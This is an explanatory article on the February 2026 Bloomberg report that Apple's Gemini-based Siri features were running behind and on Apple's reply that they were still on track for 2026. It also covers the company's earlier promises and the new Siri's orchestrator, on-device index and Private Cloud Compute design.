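# The February 2026 report of a delay to Apple's Gemini-based Siri, and what followed

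## What had Apple promised for Siri before February 2026?

Siri is Apple's digital assistant, which answers spoken or typed requests on the iPhone and the company's other devices. Apple (2011) introduced it with the iPhone 4S in October 2011 as an assistant that "helps you get things done just by asking". In June 2024 the company previewed a rebuilt version, the new Siri, which would draw on the user's own messages and emails and carry out tasks inside apps. It had still not been released on 11 February 2026, when Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported trouble in testing and a possible further delay. Apple replied the next day that the new Siri was on track for 2026. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on which of its plans Apple had publicly promised to meet.

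The new Siri is built on large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to generate language. They can also choose which actions a program should take. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models, and Apple came to rely on Google's Gemini models for the new Siri.

### Version numbers and betas

iOS is the iPhone's operating system. Apple brings out a major version every September and follows it with smaller updates, which carry a number after a point. For years the major versions simply counted upward, and iOS 18 came out in September 2024. The next one was iOS 26. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the jump at the company's developer conference, WWDC, in June 2025: the autumn releases "will power us through the coming year, 2026", so they would take that year's number, as Cult of Mac's *Goodbye iOS 19, hello iOS 26* (2025) quoted him. Carmakers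 name their models in much the same way. The scheme has two consequences that can trip up a reader. iOS 26 came out in 2025 and iOS 27 in 2026, and anyone who wrote about "iOS 19" before June 2025 meant the version that became iOS 26.

Apple released iOS 26 on 15 September 2025, and updates 26.1, 26.2 and 26.3 followed between November and February. It released iOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026 (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4*, 2026) and iOS 26.5 on 11 May (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5*, 2026). iOS 27 followed on 14 September 2026. Apple gives the same date for the release of Siri AI, its name for the finished assistant.

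Apple offers a beta, an officially unfinished version of its software, before each release. A developer beta lets app makers try new functions and, in the words of Apple's instructions, "test apps for compatibility". They turn it on in the phone's settings and report the faults they find. For a major version, Apple releases the first developer beta straight after its June keynote and a public beta in July, and the finished software is due in the autumn. The last beta before a major release is usually the release candidate. Point updates have their own betas some weeks before release, and reporters search them for signs of expected features.

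### The three features of June 2024

Apple previewed the new Siri on 10 June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its brand for the AI features in its operating systems. Within months, users could type to Siri, which also kept track of context from one request to the next and could pass questions to ChatGPT. Three other features, which were more ambitious, did not arrive, and people later referred to them as the delayed Siri.

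Personal context is Siri's ability to answer from the user's own messages, emails, photos and files. Apple (2024) gave the example "When is Mom's flight landing?", which Siri would answer by finding the flight details and checking them against live tracking. John Gruber, who writes the Apple weblog Daring Fireball, described what this requires in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). Siri must search private mail and messages for the flight, identify the current trip rather than one from 2019, and look up that flight's status. It must be right every time, because someone may be relying on the answer while driving to the airport.

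Onscreen awareness would let Siri use whatever was on the screen. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card" without reading out the address or naming the friend. Siri had a similar-looking ability from iOS 18.2, in December 2024, when it could send a screenshot to ChatGPT and relay the reply. Apple had made clear that this was different from the promised feature, according to MacRumors' *Here's What's Changing With Siri in 2025* (2025).

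Apple promised that Siri would be able to carry out hundreds of in-app actions, in Apple's own apps and in other companies'. These are operations that an app makes available to Siri through App Intents, a system for developers. One of Apple's examples was "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia", which would require Siri to find the right photos, work out which Malia the user meant, and send them to her.

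In the body of its press release, Apple described all three features in the future tense. The picture captions made stronger claims, including "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". Siri could not do this for any user in June 2024, or for more than two years afterwards.

### "Over the course of the next year"

Apple gave no date for the three features. It scheduled the first part of Apple Intelligence for autumn 2024 and said some features would come "over the course of the next year". Six months later, in the announcement of iOS 18.2, Apple (2024) still said that personal context, onscreen awareness and the new actions would arrive "in the months to come".

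The more exact dates came from the press, mostly from Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. In July 2024 he wrote that the main Siri upgrades "should arrive next spring", according to iMore's *Apple Intelligence's biggest Siri features expected next year* (2024), which also reported that he expected a beta in January. Laptop Mag's *3 huge new Siri features are coming in early 2025* narrowed this to March or April, noting that the fourth update to each of the two previous versions of iOS had come out in March. Gurman seems to have had the plan about right. Federighi said in June 2025 that Apple had been confident of delivering when it previewed the features: "We thought by December, and if not, we figured by spring". But he said this a year after the preview, and Apple's only public commitment in 2024 was a loose one that pointed to some time before the summer of 2025.

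BGR's *Apple Doubles Down On A Smarter Siri Coming Next Year* (2025) reports that Apple internally delayed the new Siri from iOS 18.4 to iOS 18.5 before abandoning both targets.

### The postponement of March 2025

On Friday 7 March 2025 an Apple spokeswoman, Jacqueline Roy, sent Gruber a statement. She first described the improvements to Siri that Apple had already released, then conceded that the personalised features would take "longer than we thought". On the new timing, she said only that "we anticipate rolling them out in the coming year".

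Such an admission is rare for Apple, which prefers not to announce products until they are ready. Gruber found only a handful of precedents, including the white iPhone 4, which was ten months late, and the AirPower charging mat, which never went on sale. Silicon UK's *Apple Confirms AI Improvements to Siri Delayed To 2026* cited Reuters as noting that Apple had earlier indicated 2025 for the improvements.

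The statement gave no reason, but one soon leaked from a staff meeting. According to Gurman's report, excerpted by the developer Simon Willison (2025) in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, the manager in charge of Siri told his team that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. That is too unreliable for an assistant that people would trust with airport pickups. Federighi later gave a compatible explanation in public, saying that the first architecture could not reach the quality Apple wanted and that the company had abandoned it for a second.

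"The coming year" is ambiguous, and much of the later argument goes back to it. 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri’s delayed features won’t ship until 2026* (2025) recalled that readers had wondered whether it meant the end of 2025 or the next twelve months, which would have run out in March 2026. Gruber offered a third reading. He argued that Apple thinks in product years that begin at WWDC each June, and that because it never talks about unannounced software, it used "the coming year" to mean the next cycle. On that reading, the features belonged to the version that became iOS 26, and Apple had until about June 2026. Part of his evidence was that the features were missing from the iOS 18.4 betas that developers already had. If Apple had meant to put them in 18.5 or 18.6, he reasoned, it would still have been on its original schedule and would not have needed to announce a delay.

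Gruber's first response was mild, saying that late features were better than unreliable ones. Within a week he was harsher. *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (Willison, 2025) quotes his essay, which said that lateness was forgivable and that the real fiasco was that "Apple pitched a story that wasn't true". He distinguished the features that Apple had demonstrated to journalists from those it had only advertised. Buyers who agreed sued Apple. Federighi responded in June interviews that the first version had been working inside the company before the 2024 preview, and heise online's *Apple software boss* reported his denial that the new Siri had been vaporware, a product that exists only as an announcement. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a prototype can run well enough for a demonstration and still fail a third of the time in ordinary use.

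### The promise of 2026

At WWDC on 9 June 2025, Federighi discussed the Siri features in only a few sentences. He said the work had "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Liedtke, 2025, *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI*, Associated Press) and that Apple looked forward to "sharing more about it in the coming year". Taken literally, this was weaker than the March statement because it promised news about the features rather than the features themselves.

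Apple confirmed the year 2026 a few days later, when Mark Spoonauer, editor of the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, interviewed Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing. Spoonauer asked whether it was fair to say 2026, and Federighi talked about the causes of the delay instead. When Spoonauer asked again, Joswiak replied, "Yeah, that's what we said, yeah." Apple had actually said "the coming year", which was ambiguous. Joswiak's answer made it the calendar year, which gave the company until 31 December 2026, later than any of the readings in circulation since March. Federighi would not be more specific. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), he promised a date only "when we're ready to seed it", meaning when Apple was about to hand out test versions.

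Tim Cook, then chief executive, made the same commitment in firmer terms. On Apple's summer earnings call with investors, he said that the company was making good progress and expected to release the features "next year". He repeated this on 30 October 2025, and MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Says Revamped Siri on Track to Launch* (2025) quotes him as saying, "as we've shared, we expect to release it next year". This was the clearest public version of the promise, but it stated only an expectation and named no month or version of iOS.

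### The target of March 2026

The March target came from Bloomberg's reporting. On 12 June 2025, the day the technology press covered Joswiak's answer, Gurman reported that Apple was aiming internally for iOS 26.4, an update that usually appears in March. 9to5Mac's *Bloomberg* (2025) summarised the report and its list of earlier internal targets, which were autumn 2024, then early 2025, then May. Apple declined to confirm the new target and said only "the coming year".

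Over the following months Gurman repeated the iOS 26.4 date in several reports, and it began to look official. Other outlets combined it with what Apple's executives had said. MacRumors, for example, opened its account of Cook's October remarks by writing, in one sentence, that the new Siri remained on track for the next year and was expected in iOS 26.4 in March or April. Cook had mentioned neither the iOS version nor the months. A hurried reader would have thought that Apple had promised a spring release.

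In mid-February 2026, MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features* (2026) argued that Apple had not missed an announced date for a second time, because it had never offered a timeline more specific than 2026. That is right if the promise is the one Joswiak and Cook made. Someone who held Apple to its written statement of March 2025 could fairly object. A September 2026 release would be a few months late under Gruber's reading of that statement, and half a year late under the plain twelve-month reading. Gruber described the advantage of keeping quiet: "you can't miss a ship date you never announced". Apple had not announced a March release, and as late as the end of January 2026 Gurman expected it to unveil the new Siri in February.

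## What did Bloomberg report, and what did Apple reply?

Gurman revised that forecast in a report that Bloomberg published in mid-afternoon New York time on 11 February. Apple declined to comment. It had released iOS 26.3 earlier that day, and people who follow the company were waiting for the first beta of the next release, iOS 26.4. M.G. Siegler (2026) recalled in *Apple Cannot Be Sirious* that Gurman had said to expect the beta in the week of 23 February.

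### What Gurman claimed

In a Bloomberg article that The Edge Singapore reprinted in full as *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, Gurman reported that until January, Apple had kept to its internal target of March. Testing then found new faults, mainly wrong or slow handling of requests, and Apple began working to spread the features over several releases. Some might have to wait for iOS 26.5 in May or iOS 27 in September.

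He was fairly firm that the March target had existed, that the tests had gone wrong, and that Apple was reworking its schedule. He hedged almost everything about the future, writing that the snags were "potentially" pushing back several functions, that Apple was "possibly" postponing some of them, and that this was "a fluid situation" in which the plans could change again. He did not write that Apple had postponed everything, and he gave a reason to expect that some of the new functions would still arrive in March.

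Bloomberg also changed the key sentence. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly pushing back Gemini-powered Siri features beyond iOS 26.4* quoted the original wording on the day of the report, which said Apple might postpone "at least some features until at least iOS 26.5". The updated text has "some features" instead of "at least some features". An editor may simply have disliked the repetition of "at least", but the new wording leaves less room for a postponement of everything.

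Most of the evidence came from people familiar with the matter, who wanted to stay anonymous because the deliberations were private. They described the March target, the faults and the new plan. Gurman did not say how many sources there were or what jobs they held. He also described test versions of iOS 26.5 that Apple makes for its own staff. He seems to have relied on employees for this too, but a switch in a settings menu is easier to describe accurately than what executives intend.

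In the preceding days, Apple had told engineers to test the new Siri features on iOS 26.5, and Gurman inferred that the features might have been delayed by at least one release. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because staff had tested two other functions, web search and image generation, on both iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5. A feature's presence in the later build therefore did not mean it was absent from the earlier one.

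The condition of the software was better evidence. Gruber (2026) reasoned that features meant for iOS 26.4 should already have been in good shape inside Apple by mid-February, and he found it hard to see how they could make that release if they were in bad shape. He also gave weight to Gurman's record, because Gurman's reports of Siri delays a year earlier had been "exactly right".

According to Gurman, the new Siri ran so slowly in late 2025, before the tests of early 2026, that people working on it thought Apple would have to delay it by months. Executives kept to the date because they did not want an update announced in June 2024 to slip past spring 2026. Only weeks before the report, Apple was still planning to unveil the new Siri in February. Gurman had written on 21 January that Apple planned the promised update for iOS 26.4, in a report excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops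 ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026). If both of his reports were right, either the plan changed within those three weeks or he learned of the change during them.

Gurman wrote that Apple's strictness about privacy "may" be one reason for the trouble with personal data. He cited a staff meeting the week before, where Federighi told employees that the rest of the industry sends users' questions to servers where companies log them and train on them. Federighi said Apple keeps such data on the device or on privacy-protecting servers, and trains its models on licensed material and on synthetic data, which imitates real use. But Federighi was recommending this approach to his staff, and nothing Gurman quoted from him concerns a delay, so the connection is Gurman's own.

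### The schedule, feature by feature

Gurman described different prospects for different features, and a headline such as "Siri delayed again" loses most of that.

| Feature | Condition, as Gurman reported it | Release he thought possible |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | "Especially likely to slip"; staff could switch on a "preview" in iOS 26.5 | iOS 26.5 or later |
| Advanced in-app actions | Running behind; early support in iOS 26.5, but unreliable | None named, though later than first planned |
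| Onscreen awareness | No separate account | None named |
| Web search | In test versions of both iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5 | iOS 26.4 still possible |
| Image generation | In test versions of both, but "finicky" | iOS 26.4 still possible |
| Campo, a chatbot version of Siri | A separate project, in development | iOS 27, in September 2026 |

Personal context had the worst outlook. Gurman gave the example of asking Siri to search old text messages for a podcast a friend had shared and play it immediately. Siegler called this ability the "marquee selling-point" of Apple's 2024 presentation. For in-app actions, the problems were with the most advanced commands, such as finding an image, editing it and sending it to a contact with one spoken sentence. Gurman did not discuss simpler commands.

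Gurman gave no separate status for onscreen awareness, the remaining feature promised in June 2024. MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems* reported that employees had found all the promised features in iOS 26.5, including onscreen awareness. But Gurman's text mentions early support for "these features" directly after the passage on in-app actions, without listing them.

Apple had not announced the web search and image generation features. The search tool resembled the chatbot Perplexity and would give users a written summary of information from the web, with links to its sources. Image generation used the same engine as Image Playground, Apple's app for making pictures with AI. Because staff had tested both features on iOS 26.4, Gurman thought that some of the new functions could still arrive on the earlier schedule. These unannounced features had a better chance of a March release than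 the ones Apple had advertised since 2024.

Campo was a separate project with its own schedule. In January Gurman had spelled the code name "Campos" and described a chatbot that would replace the existing Siri interface. Users would still open it by voice or with the iPhone's side button, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Revamp Siri as Built-In Chatbot to Fend Off OpenAI* (2026). The update intended for iOS 26.4, by contrast, kept the existing interface. In February Gurman added that Campo would run on Google's servers with a more advanced Gemini model. It would find files, control functions across the operating system and work inside Apple's Mail, Calendar and Safari apps. Apple was also testing a separate Siri app for managing past conversations.

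Gurman did not report any delay to Campo, but others speculated about one. In 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri*, Benjamin Mayo wondered whether the iOS 27 work might slip too if "the more primitive stuff" was behind. iDrop News, in *Siri’s Massive AI Overhaul is Still Coming This Year, Apple Insists*, considered a delay into 2027 more likely than not, though it acknowledged that the chatbot was still only a rumour.

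### The preview switch

The report said that internal builds of iOS 26.5 included a setting that let employees turn on a "preview" of personal context. Gurman thought Apple might be considering warning customers that the first release was incomplete or unreliable, much as it does with betas of new operating systems. iDrop News' *Siri 2.0* suggested that Apple might put a large "Beta" label on the whole of the new Siri and require users to opt in, as it had with the first part of Apple Intelligence in iOS 18.1.

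If Gurman read the switch correctly, it was partly good news for people waiting for personal context. It would mean that Apple was considering releasing the feature in iOS 26.5 despite its faults, and letting customers decide whether to put up with them. Apple would have little reason to include a warning label in the May update if it planned to hold the feature back until September.

AppleInsider's *Siri Apple Intelligence upgrades still coming in 2026 in spite of rumors* suggested that the report may have mistaken an internal feature flag for a sign of delay. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off, and programmers often use one to keep unfinished work out of their colleagues' way. Such a flag would not be evidence of what Apple planned to release to the public, or when. The label "preview" fits Gurman's reading somewhat better, as does a notice in the same builds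 that described new Siri enhancements, but Apple could have written both for its own testers. Apple later released Siri AI as a beta, though with iOS 27 rather than iOS 26.5. That supports Gurman's guess about a warning but doesn't prove what the switch was for in February.

Even if AppleInsider was right to doubt the switch, that would not have disproved the report, because Gurman's sources had told him directly about the postponements. He used the switch only to guess at the form of a later release. AppleInsider also objected that the problems dated from December or January. That is true of the slowness in late 2025, but Gurman placed the new snags in "recent weeks" and the instruction to engineers in "recent days". Finally, AppleInsider argued that Apple's executives would be unlikely to keep promoting the launch if the project were in serious trouble, but Apple had advertised the new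 Siri's features in 2024 and then postponed them in March 2025.

### What Apple told CNBC

Before Apple replied, some news outlets had made the delay sound more certain than Gurman had. MacRumors wrote that the features "will be spread" over several releases and that Apple could postpone "some or all" of them. Steve Kovach of the business news channel CNBC omitted Gurman's "possibly" when he told viewers that, according to Bloomberg, the update was "not going to come out until May", and perhaps not with every feature even then. 9to5Mac was more optimistic than Gurman. On 11 February it assured readers that both personal context and the in-app actions should still arrive in an update to iOS 26, though Gurman had given no such assurance and had named iOS 27 as a possibility.

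Apple replied on 12 February, the day its shares fell by five per cent. Jennifer Elias's online story for CNBC about the fall said, "Apple told CNBC it is still on track to launch in 2026," as quoted in Matthew Cassinelli's blog post *CNBC*. On air, CNBC's Kovach said, "Apple says they will do it as promised by the end of this year", according to a transcription by iDrop News.

CNBC had asked Apple for comment, according to AppleInsider, so Apple's reply was not unprompted. But Apple had declined to comment to Bloomberg the day before. Juli Clover, in MacRumors' *Apple Confirms Revamped Siri is Still Coming in 2026*, attributed the change to the fall in Apple's share price. That seems likely, although Apple did not give its reasons. Elias's sentence paraphrases Apple without naming a spokesperson. Other outlets that put "still on track to launch in 2026" in quotation marks were quoting CNBC's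 wording, which may not match Apple's.

Apple's reply also did not specify which changes it covered. T3's *Gemini-powered Siri "still on track" for 2026 release* noted that it could refer to the features announced in 2024 or to the larger overhaul in iOS 27. Mayo took it to cover the three features from 2024. Kovach's phrase "as promised" supports that reading, because Apple had not publicly promised a chatbot. But the reply does not commit Apple to delivering all three features at once, in every language, or in finished form.

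Apple's February reply also contained no new commitment. When Apple and Google announced their partnership on 12 January, their joint statement, published by Google (2026), mentioned "a more personalized Siri coming this year", so the word "still" in the February reply was accurate.

### Whether the two statements conflict

Gurman's Bloomberg report and Apple's reply do not contradict each other. Gurman wrote about an internal target for a single release, while Apple's reply gave only a year, 2026. The latest release he named was iOS 27, due in September 2026, more than three months before the end of that year. He also noted that Apple had never publicly announced anything more specific than 2026.

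Apple's reply and Gurman's report could both have been correct unless the release came very early or very late. If Apple had released all the promised features in March, its reply would have been true and Gurman's report badly wrong. If it had released them in May or September, both would have been correct. If it had released nothing by the end of December, its reply would have been false, and Gurman would have been right about the delay but too optimistic about its length.

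Apple's statement was the easier one to test, since anyone could check on 31 December 2026 whether the new Siri had launched. The word "launch" was somewhat vague, because Apple could have released one of the three features and claimed success. "On track" is harder to check because it describes the state of Apple's plan on 12 February. If that plan had already slipped into 2027, the statement would have been false on the day Apple made it, and no outsider could have known.

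Parts of Gurman's report were almost impossible to disprove, because he said only that something would "possibly" happen. His most testable forecast was that personal context was especially likely to miss iOS 26.4, and a working version in March would have been strong evidence against it. Only documents or testimony from inside Apple could settle whether the internal target existed. The release of iOS 26.4 without the new Siri would be equally consistent with a missed target and with Apple never having aimed for March.

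Bloomberg published further evidence for the target on 9 March. Apple had planned to release a smart home display that month, when it hoped the new Siri would be ready, but had postponed it until later in the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026). The target is more believable because a second product depended on it, but the report is not independent confirmation, since it came from the same news organisation and again relied on anonymous sources.

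Apple's reply did not say that the March release was safe. If it was, saying so would have helped, because Apple's shares had just had a very bad day, partly because of a report that the release was in trouble. Mayo observed that the company had neither confirmed nor denied the claims about its internal schedule. This is only weak evidence for Gurman, because Apple seldom discusses the contents of unannounced software, whether the news is good or bad.

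Commentators mostly agreed on the logic but argued over the word "delay". Clover wrote that there was "no actual delay yet". Cult of Mac's *Apple pushes back on reports of another Siri delay* agreed that Apple was technically keeping to its timeline, but added that the timeline was broad. The blogger Matt Birchler rejected this defence, and the round-up *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed* (2026) quotes his reply to people who asked how Apple could delay something it had never given a date for. He wrote that companies plan and delay products internally all the time, whatever they have told customers, and that Apple had in any case advertised these features as coming in 2024.

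Birchler has the stronger argument about Gurman's report. Gurman had described a delay against an internal plan, which is a real delay whether or not the public knew the plan. Clover's point applies to a different complaint, that Apple had broken its promise a second time. The two complaints were easy to confuse, and Cassinelli admitted that even he had come to treat the March date as fact. Siegler thought the leaks themselves were hurting Apple, which now looked late by a schedule it had never published.

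iDrop News found Apple's reply reassuring for anyone who feared a wait until iOS 27.4 or later, which would have meant 2027. The German technology site heise was less reassured, concluding in *Apple comments on renewed Siri delay* that Apple was leaving room for another postponement. Both readings are fair, because the reply, if trusted, ruled out a delay into 2027 but allowed any shorter one.

Gruber saw a practical reason to expect a long delay. An update in May would come close to WWDC in June, when Apple turns to the next major version, so a feature that missed iOS 26.4 might as well wait for iOS 27. iDrop News cited iOS 18.5, a year earlier, as a precedent. *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* (MacRumors, 2026) reported that the first beta of iOS 26.5, released on 30 March, again had none of the new Siri features. *Siri AI launches in English this month* (Mendes, 2026) reported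 that Apple did not confirm a September launch, in English first, until 9 September.

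## How does the new Siri handle a request?

The Siri that Apple released in September 2026 was at least its second attempt at the features it announced in June 2024. Apple executives have twice said publicly that the company abandoned the first attempt because of its architecture, meaning how the program's parts divide up the work and pass it to one another.

### The first and second architectures

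In his June 2025 interview with Tom's Guide, Federighi said Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri. The first already worked, he said, and engineers spent the months after the 2024 preview trying to make it dependable across more apps and more kinds of search. The second had a deeper architecture, which Apple had wanted to adopt eventually. When the first version still fell short in spring 2025, Apple moved to the second.

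Mike Rockwell, who took charge of Siri in 2025, explained the rebuild to reporters after the WWDC keynote on 8 June 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him as saying that "last year" Apple had a working version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". That version added tool calling, which lets a language model trigger functions in other software, such as sending a message. The team felt that it fell short of what they wanted and chose their other design, which needed much more extensive changes. In Rockwell's words, Apple "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt Siri on its new models.

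The original Siri matched what people said to commands that programmers had prepared. In the first version of the new Siri, the language model had to work alongside that older system, which helps explain what Federighi meant by the limits of the first architecture.

The dates in the two accounts don't quite match. The first version Federighi described was working in 2024, while Rockwell spoke of 2025. Rockwell could have meant a later version, which would mean Apple started over twice, the second time while it was already aiming for iOS 26.4. The simpler reading is that both men were describing the same decision in spring 2025 to drop a roughly year-old prototype. But then neither account explains the problems in early 2026, because Apple set its March 2026 target after that decision. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026) noted that the executives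 did not discuss the false starts of the previous two years.

In his February report for Bloomberg, Gurman wrote that the new Siri used an architecture code-named Linwood internally, which relied on Apple's own large language models and now incorporated technology from Google's Gemini team. Apple does not use that name in its announcement of Siri AI, its security documentation or its talks for developers. It is still fairly safe to infer that Linwood became Siri AI, since the two share the promised features and the combination of Apple models with Google technology. But Siri AI also has its own app and holds long conversations, which Gurman had described as part of Campo, the separate project for iOS 27. Apple may have merged the two projects or built one on top of the other. The version that employees were testing in February could have differed in many details from the one Apple documented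 in June.

### From a spoken sentence to a prompt

At WWDC Apple demonstrated almost the same task that Gurman had used in February to illustrate personal context. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) reported that Siri found a podcast someone had recommended in a message and played it. A user might say, "Play the podcast Anna sent me." Apple has described the parts of the system in enough detail to follow this request through most of them, though it has not published a log of what happens inside the phone.

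If the request is spoken, a speech recognition model first turns the recording into text. Federighi told reporters that models on the device handle both understanding speech and producing Siri's voice, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. This may not hold for every user. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that Siri's settings show whether a particular device processes speech itself. If it doesn't, the recording goes to Apple's servers, which store it only if the user has opted in to help improve Siri.

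The text then reaches the system orchestrator, the central component of the design. According to TechRadar's account of the talk, the orchestrator builds a prompt (the instructions and information that a language model receives) and chooses which model to send it to. It can also draw on three sources on the phone: the Spotlight index of personal content, the App Toolbox of available actions, and whatever is on the screen. Apple (2026) states that the index and the toolbox "work entirely on device".

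In Hindustan Times' *Inside Apple's AI architecture* (2026), Federighi contrasts this with an ordinary chatbot, which he describes as an app or web page that passes the user's question to language models on somebody's servers. The chatbot has no information about Anna or her messages unless the user has connected it to them. Siri can already access the messages, so the difficulty is finding the right one.

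Apple has not made clear which part of Siri plans the steps. It says the orchestrator coordinates the other parts, which might mean that it draws up the plan or only passes requests and results back and forth. Apple's overview of the models assigns "agentic tool use" to the largest one. The term usually means that a model picks a tool, reads the result and then picks the next tool. So for harder requests, the language model probably works out the plan and the orchestrator carries it out. The podcast request needs only two steps, and Siri must finish the first before it can play the episode.

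### Finding Anna's message

Spotlight is the search function built into Apple's operating systems. It uses an index that the phone compiles in advance from the user's messages, emails, photos, notes and other content, so a search does not have to open every item. Apple calls it a semantic index, which means it can match items by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for a podcast from Anna should therefore find a message that contains only a link and the words "you have to hear this".

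Apple rebuilt this index for iOS 27. In Apple's *Keynote* (2026), the manager Stacey Ford said that the new version was more stable and covered both old and new content more completely. After the update, the phone must first index everything already on it, and then it adds new items almost immediately. Ford presented this as an improvement to ordinary search that addressed a familiar complaint that an item "just won't show up". Siri AI depends on the same index, so it cannot find Anna's message if the index is missing it, however good the language model is.

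Some of Apple's demonstrations needed more from the index than the podcast request does. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) describes one for reporters in which Rockwell asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri assembled the answer from separate text messages. Siri had to find these messages and recognise that they were about the same lunch.

Content from other companies' apps enters the index only if their developers contribute it. Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a talk for developers, explains that apps use App Intents to label their content with standard descriptions called entity schemas, such as "message", "contact" or "conversation". Apple has trained Siri's language models to recognise these descriptions. In the talk's example, an engineer added the labels to a sample origami app with its own chat function and put the content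 in the index. Siri could then answer "who's coming to origami night?" from messages in that chat.

So if Anna sent the podcast through a chat app whose developer has not done this work, Siri will not find it through Spotlight. If the message is already open, Siri can use onscreen awareness instead. Another tool lets developers link each item on the screen to its description in the app, so that the user can say "this photo" or "the second message". Siri can act on the item reliably only if the developer has added this link.

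### Playing the episode

The App Toolbox identifies which actions in the user's apps could fulfil the request. Developers describe these actions with a second set of standard templates, called intent schemas, which cover common kinds of apps such as messaging, photo editing and task management. Because Siri already recognizes the templates, users do not have to learn fixed phrases, and developers do not have to list every way people might phrase a request. Apple also told developers that their apps would benefit from later improvements to Siri's language understanding without code changes.

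For the podcast, the toolbox would have to offer an action that plays an episode, and Siri would have to pass it the episode that Anna recommended. The origami demonstration shows why letting Siri act takes separate work from letting it find information. At first, Siri could tell the engineer that her colleague Richard was thinking of bringing pizza, but the app had not yet given it a way to reply. She could tell Siri to text Richard and ask for a vegetarian pizza only after she had connected the app's send function to the matching template.

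Siri then asked, "Ready to send it?" and waited for her to agree. In the keynote it played a song without asking for approval, so it would probably start the podcast straight away. That makes sense, because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it, while a podcast is easy to stop.

Rockwell's keynote demonstration chained several of these abilities. With a photo of the Californian coast on his screen, he asked where it was, and Siri identified the beach. He then asked for his friend Jeff's new address, which Jeff had sent him but he had never saved. Finally, he asked for directions to the rock arch in the photo "with a stop at Jeff's". Siri had to retain the place from the first answer, take the address from the second and pass both to a navigation function, so an error at any stage would have sent him to the wrong place.

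### On the phone or on a server

A language model interprets the request, either on the phone or on a server. Every phone that supports Siri AI has a model on it, the newest phones have a larger one, and Apple runs even larger models on servers. Macworld's *How much Gemini is really inside Siri AI?* (2026) gives turning on a light, starting a timer and asking for the weather as examples of requests handled on the device. A request for several paragraphs of text goes to a server.

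Apple has not published the rule the orchestrator uses to choose a model. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said only that the aim is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the shortest wait. Apple has been more specific about some kinds of request. For example, when Siri looks something up on the web, a server model writes the answer.

The podcast request could be handled on the phone or on Apple's servers. It is short, which makes the phone more likely, but it needs a search and then an action, and Apple keeps its largest model for demanding work with tools. An older phone with the smaller model may need the server more often than a new one, though Apple has not confirmed this. Users can check afterwards which requests the phone sent to Apple's AI servers, using a log described in Apple's privacy notice of 14 September 2026. They can turn the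 log on in the phone's settings and export it as a file.

Whichever model handles the request, the phone plays the episode. If Siri replies aloud, a model on the device produces the voice. The exchange also appears in the Siri app, which syncs the history to the user's other devices through iCloud. If the user then asks for a fact about the world, such as who the podcast's guest is, Siri consults what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service. Apple says it built the service over many years, and Federighi said the service does not use Google Search as its foundation.

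### What Private Cloud Compute does with the data

The servers belong to Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the device. Apple designed it so that even its own staff could not read a request. Most cloud services protect data in transit and in storage, but their operators can usually read it during processing, and many keep it afterwards.

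The phone first gathers the data the server model will need. Macworld gives the example of a user who asks Siri to write an email listing what each guest is bringing to a potluck. The orchestrator might collect the relevant text messages from the index and perhaps add a screenshot. For the podcast request, it would need little more than Anna's message. The index stays on the phone, so the server receives only the data selected for the request.

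Before sending anything, the phone checks what software the server is running. It accepts only software that carries Apple's digital signature, which nobody else should be able to produce. The phone encrypts the request and sends it to the server, which processes it and returns an encrypted answer. The server then discards the request, the accompanying data and the result.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements behind this procedure. "Stateless computation" means that the server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it. "Enforceable guarantees" means that the technology itself must protect the data, without relying on employees to follow a policy. "No privileged runtime access" rules out the special access that engineers usually have for repairing a running server. "Non-targetability" means that an attacker should not be able to single out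 one person's requests without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" means that outsiders can check the other four requirements.

Apple's privacy notice states limits to the promise to delete data. Apple may record the approximate size of a request and its answer, the features involved and how long the request took. Apple says that this record contains none of the content and that the company cannot link it to a person's account. The deletion also applies only to the server, since the Siri app keeps the conversation for the user.

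Outsiders can check the system. Apple publishes the finished software that runs on the servers, so researchers can take it apart and look for anything that stores or leaks data. Apple devices connect only to servers whose software appears in a public log, so the company could not easily show researchers one program and run another. Apple gives researchers tools for this work and pays rewards for finding serious flaws. It has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers for use.

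These checks have turned up at least one real problem. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher at the security company describes finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned a $150,000 reward. The discovery shows that outsiders can seriously examine the system and that Apple's design did not prevent every mistake.

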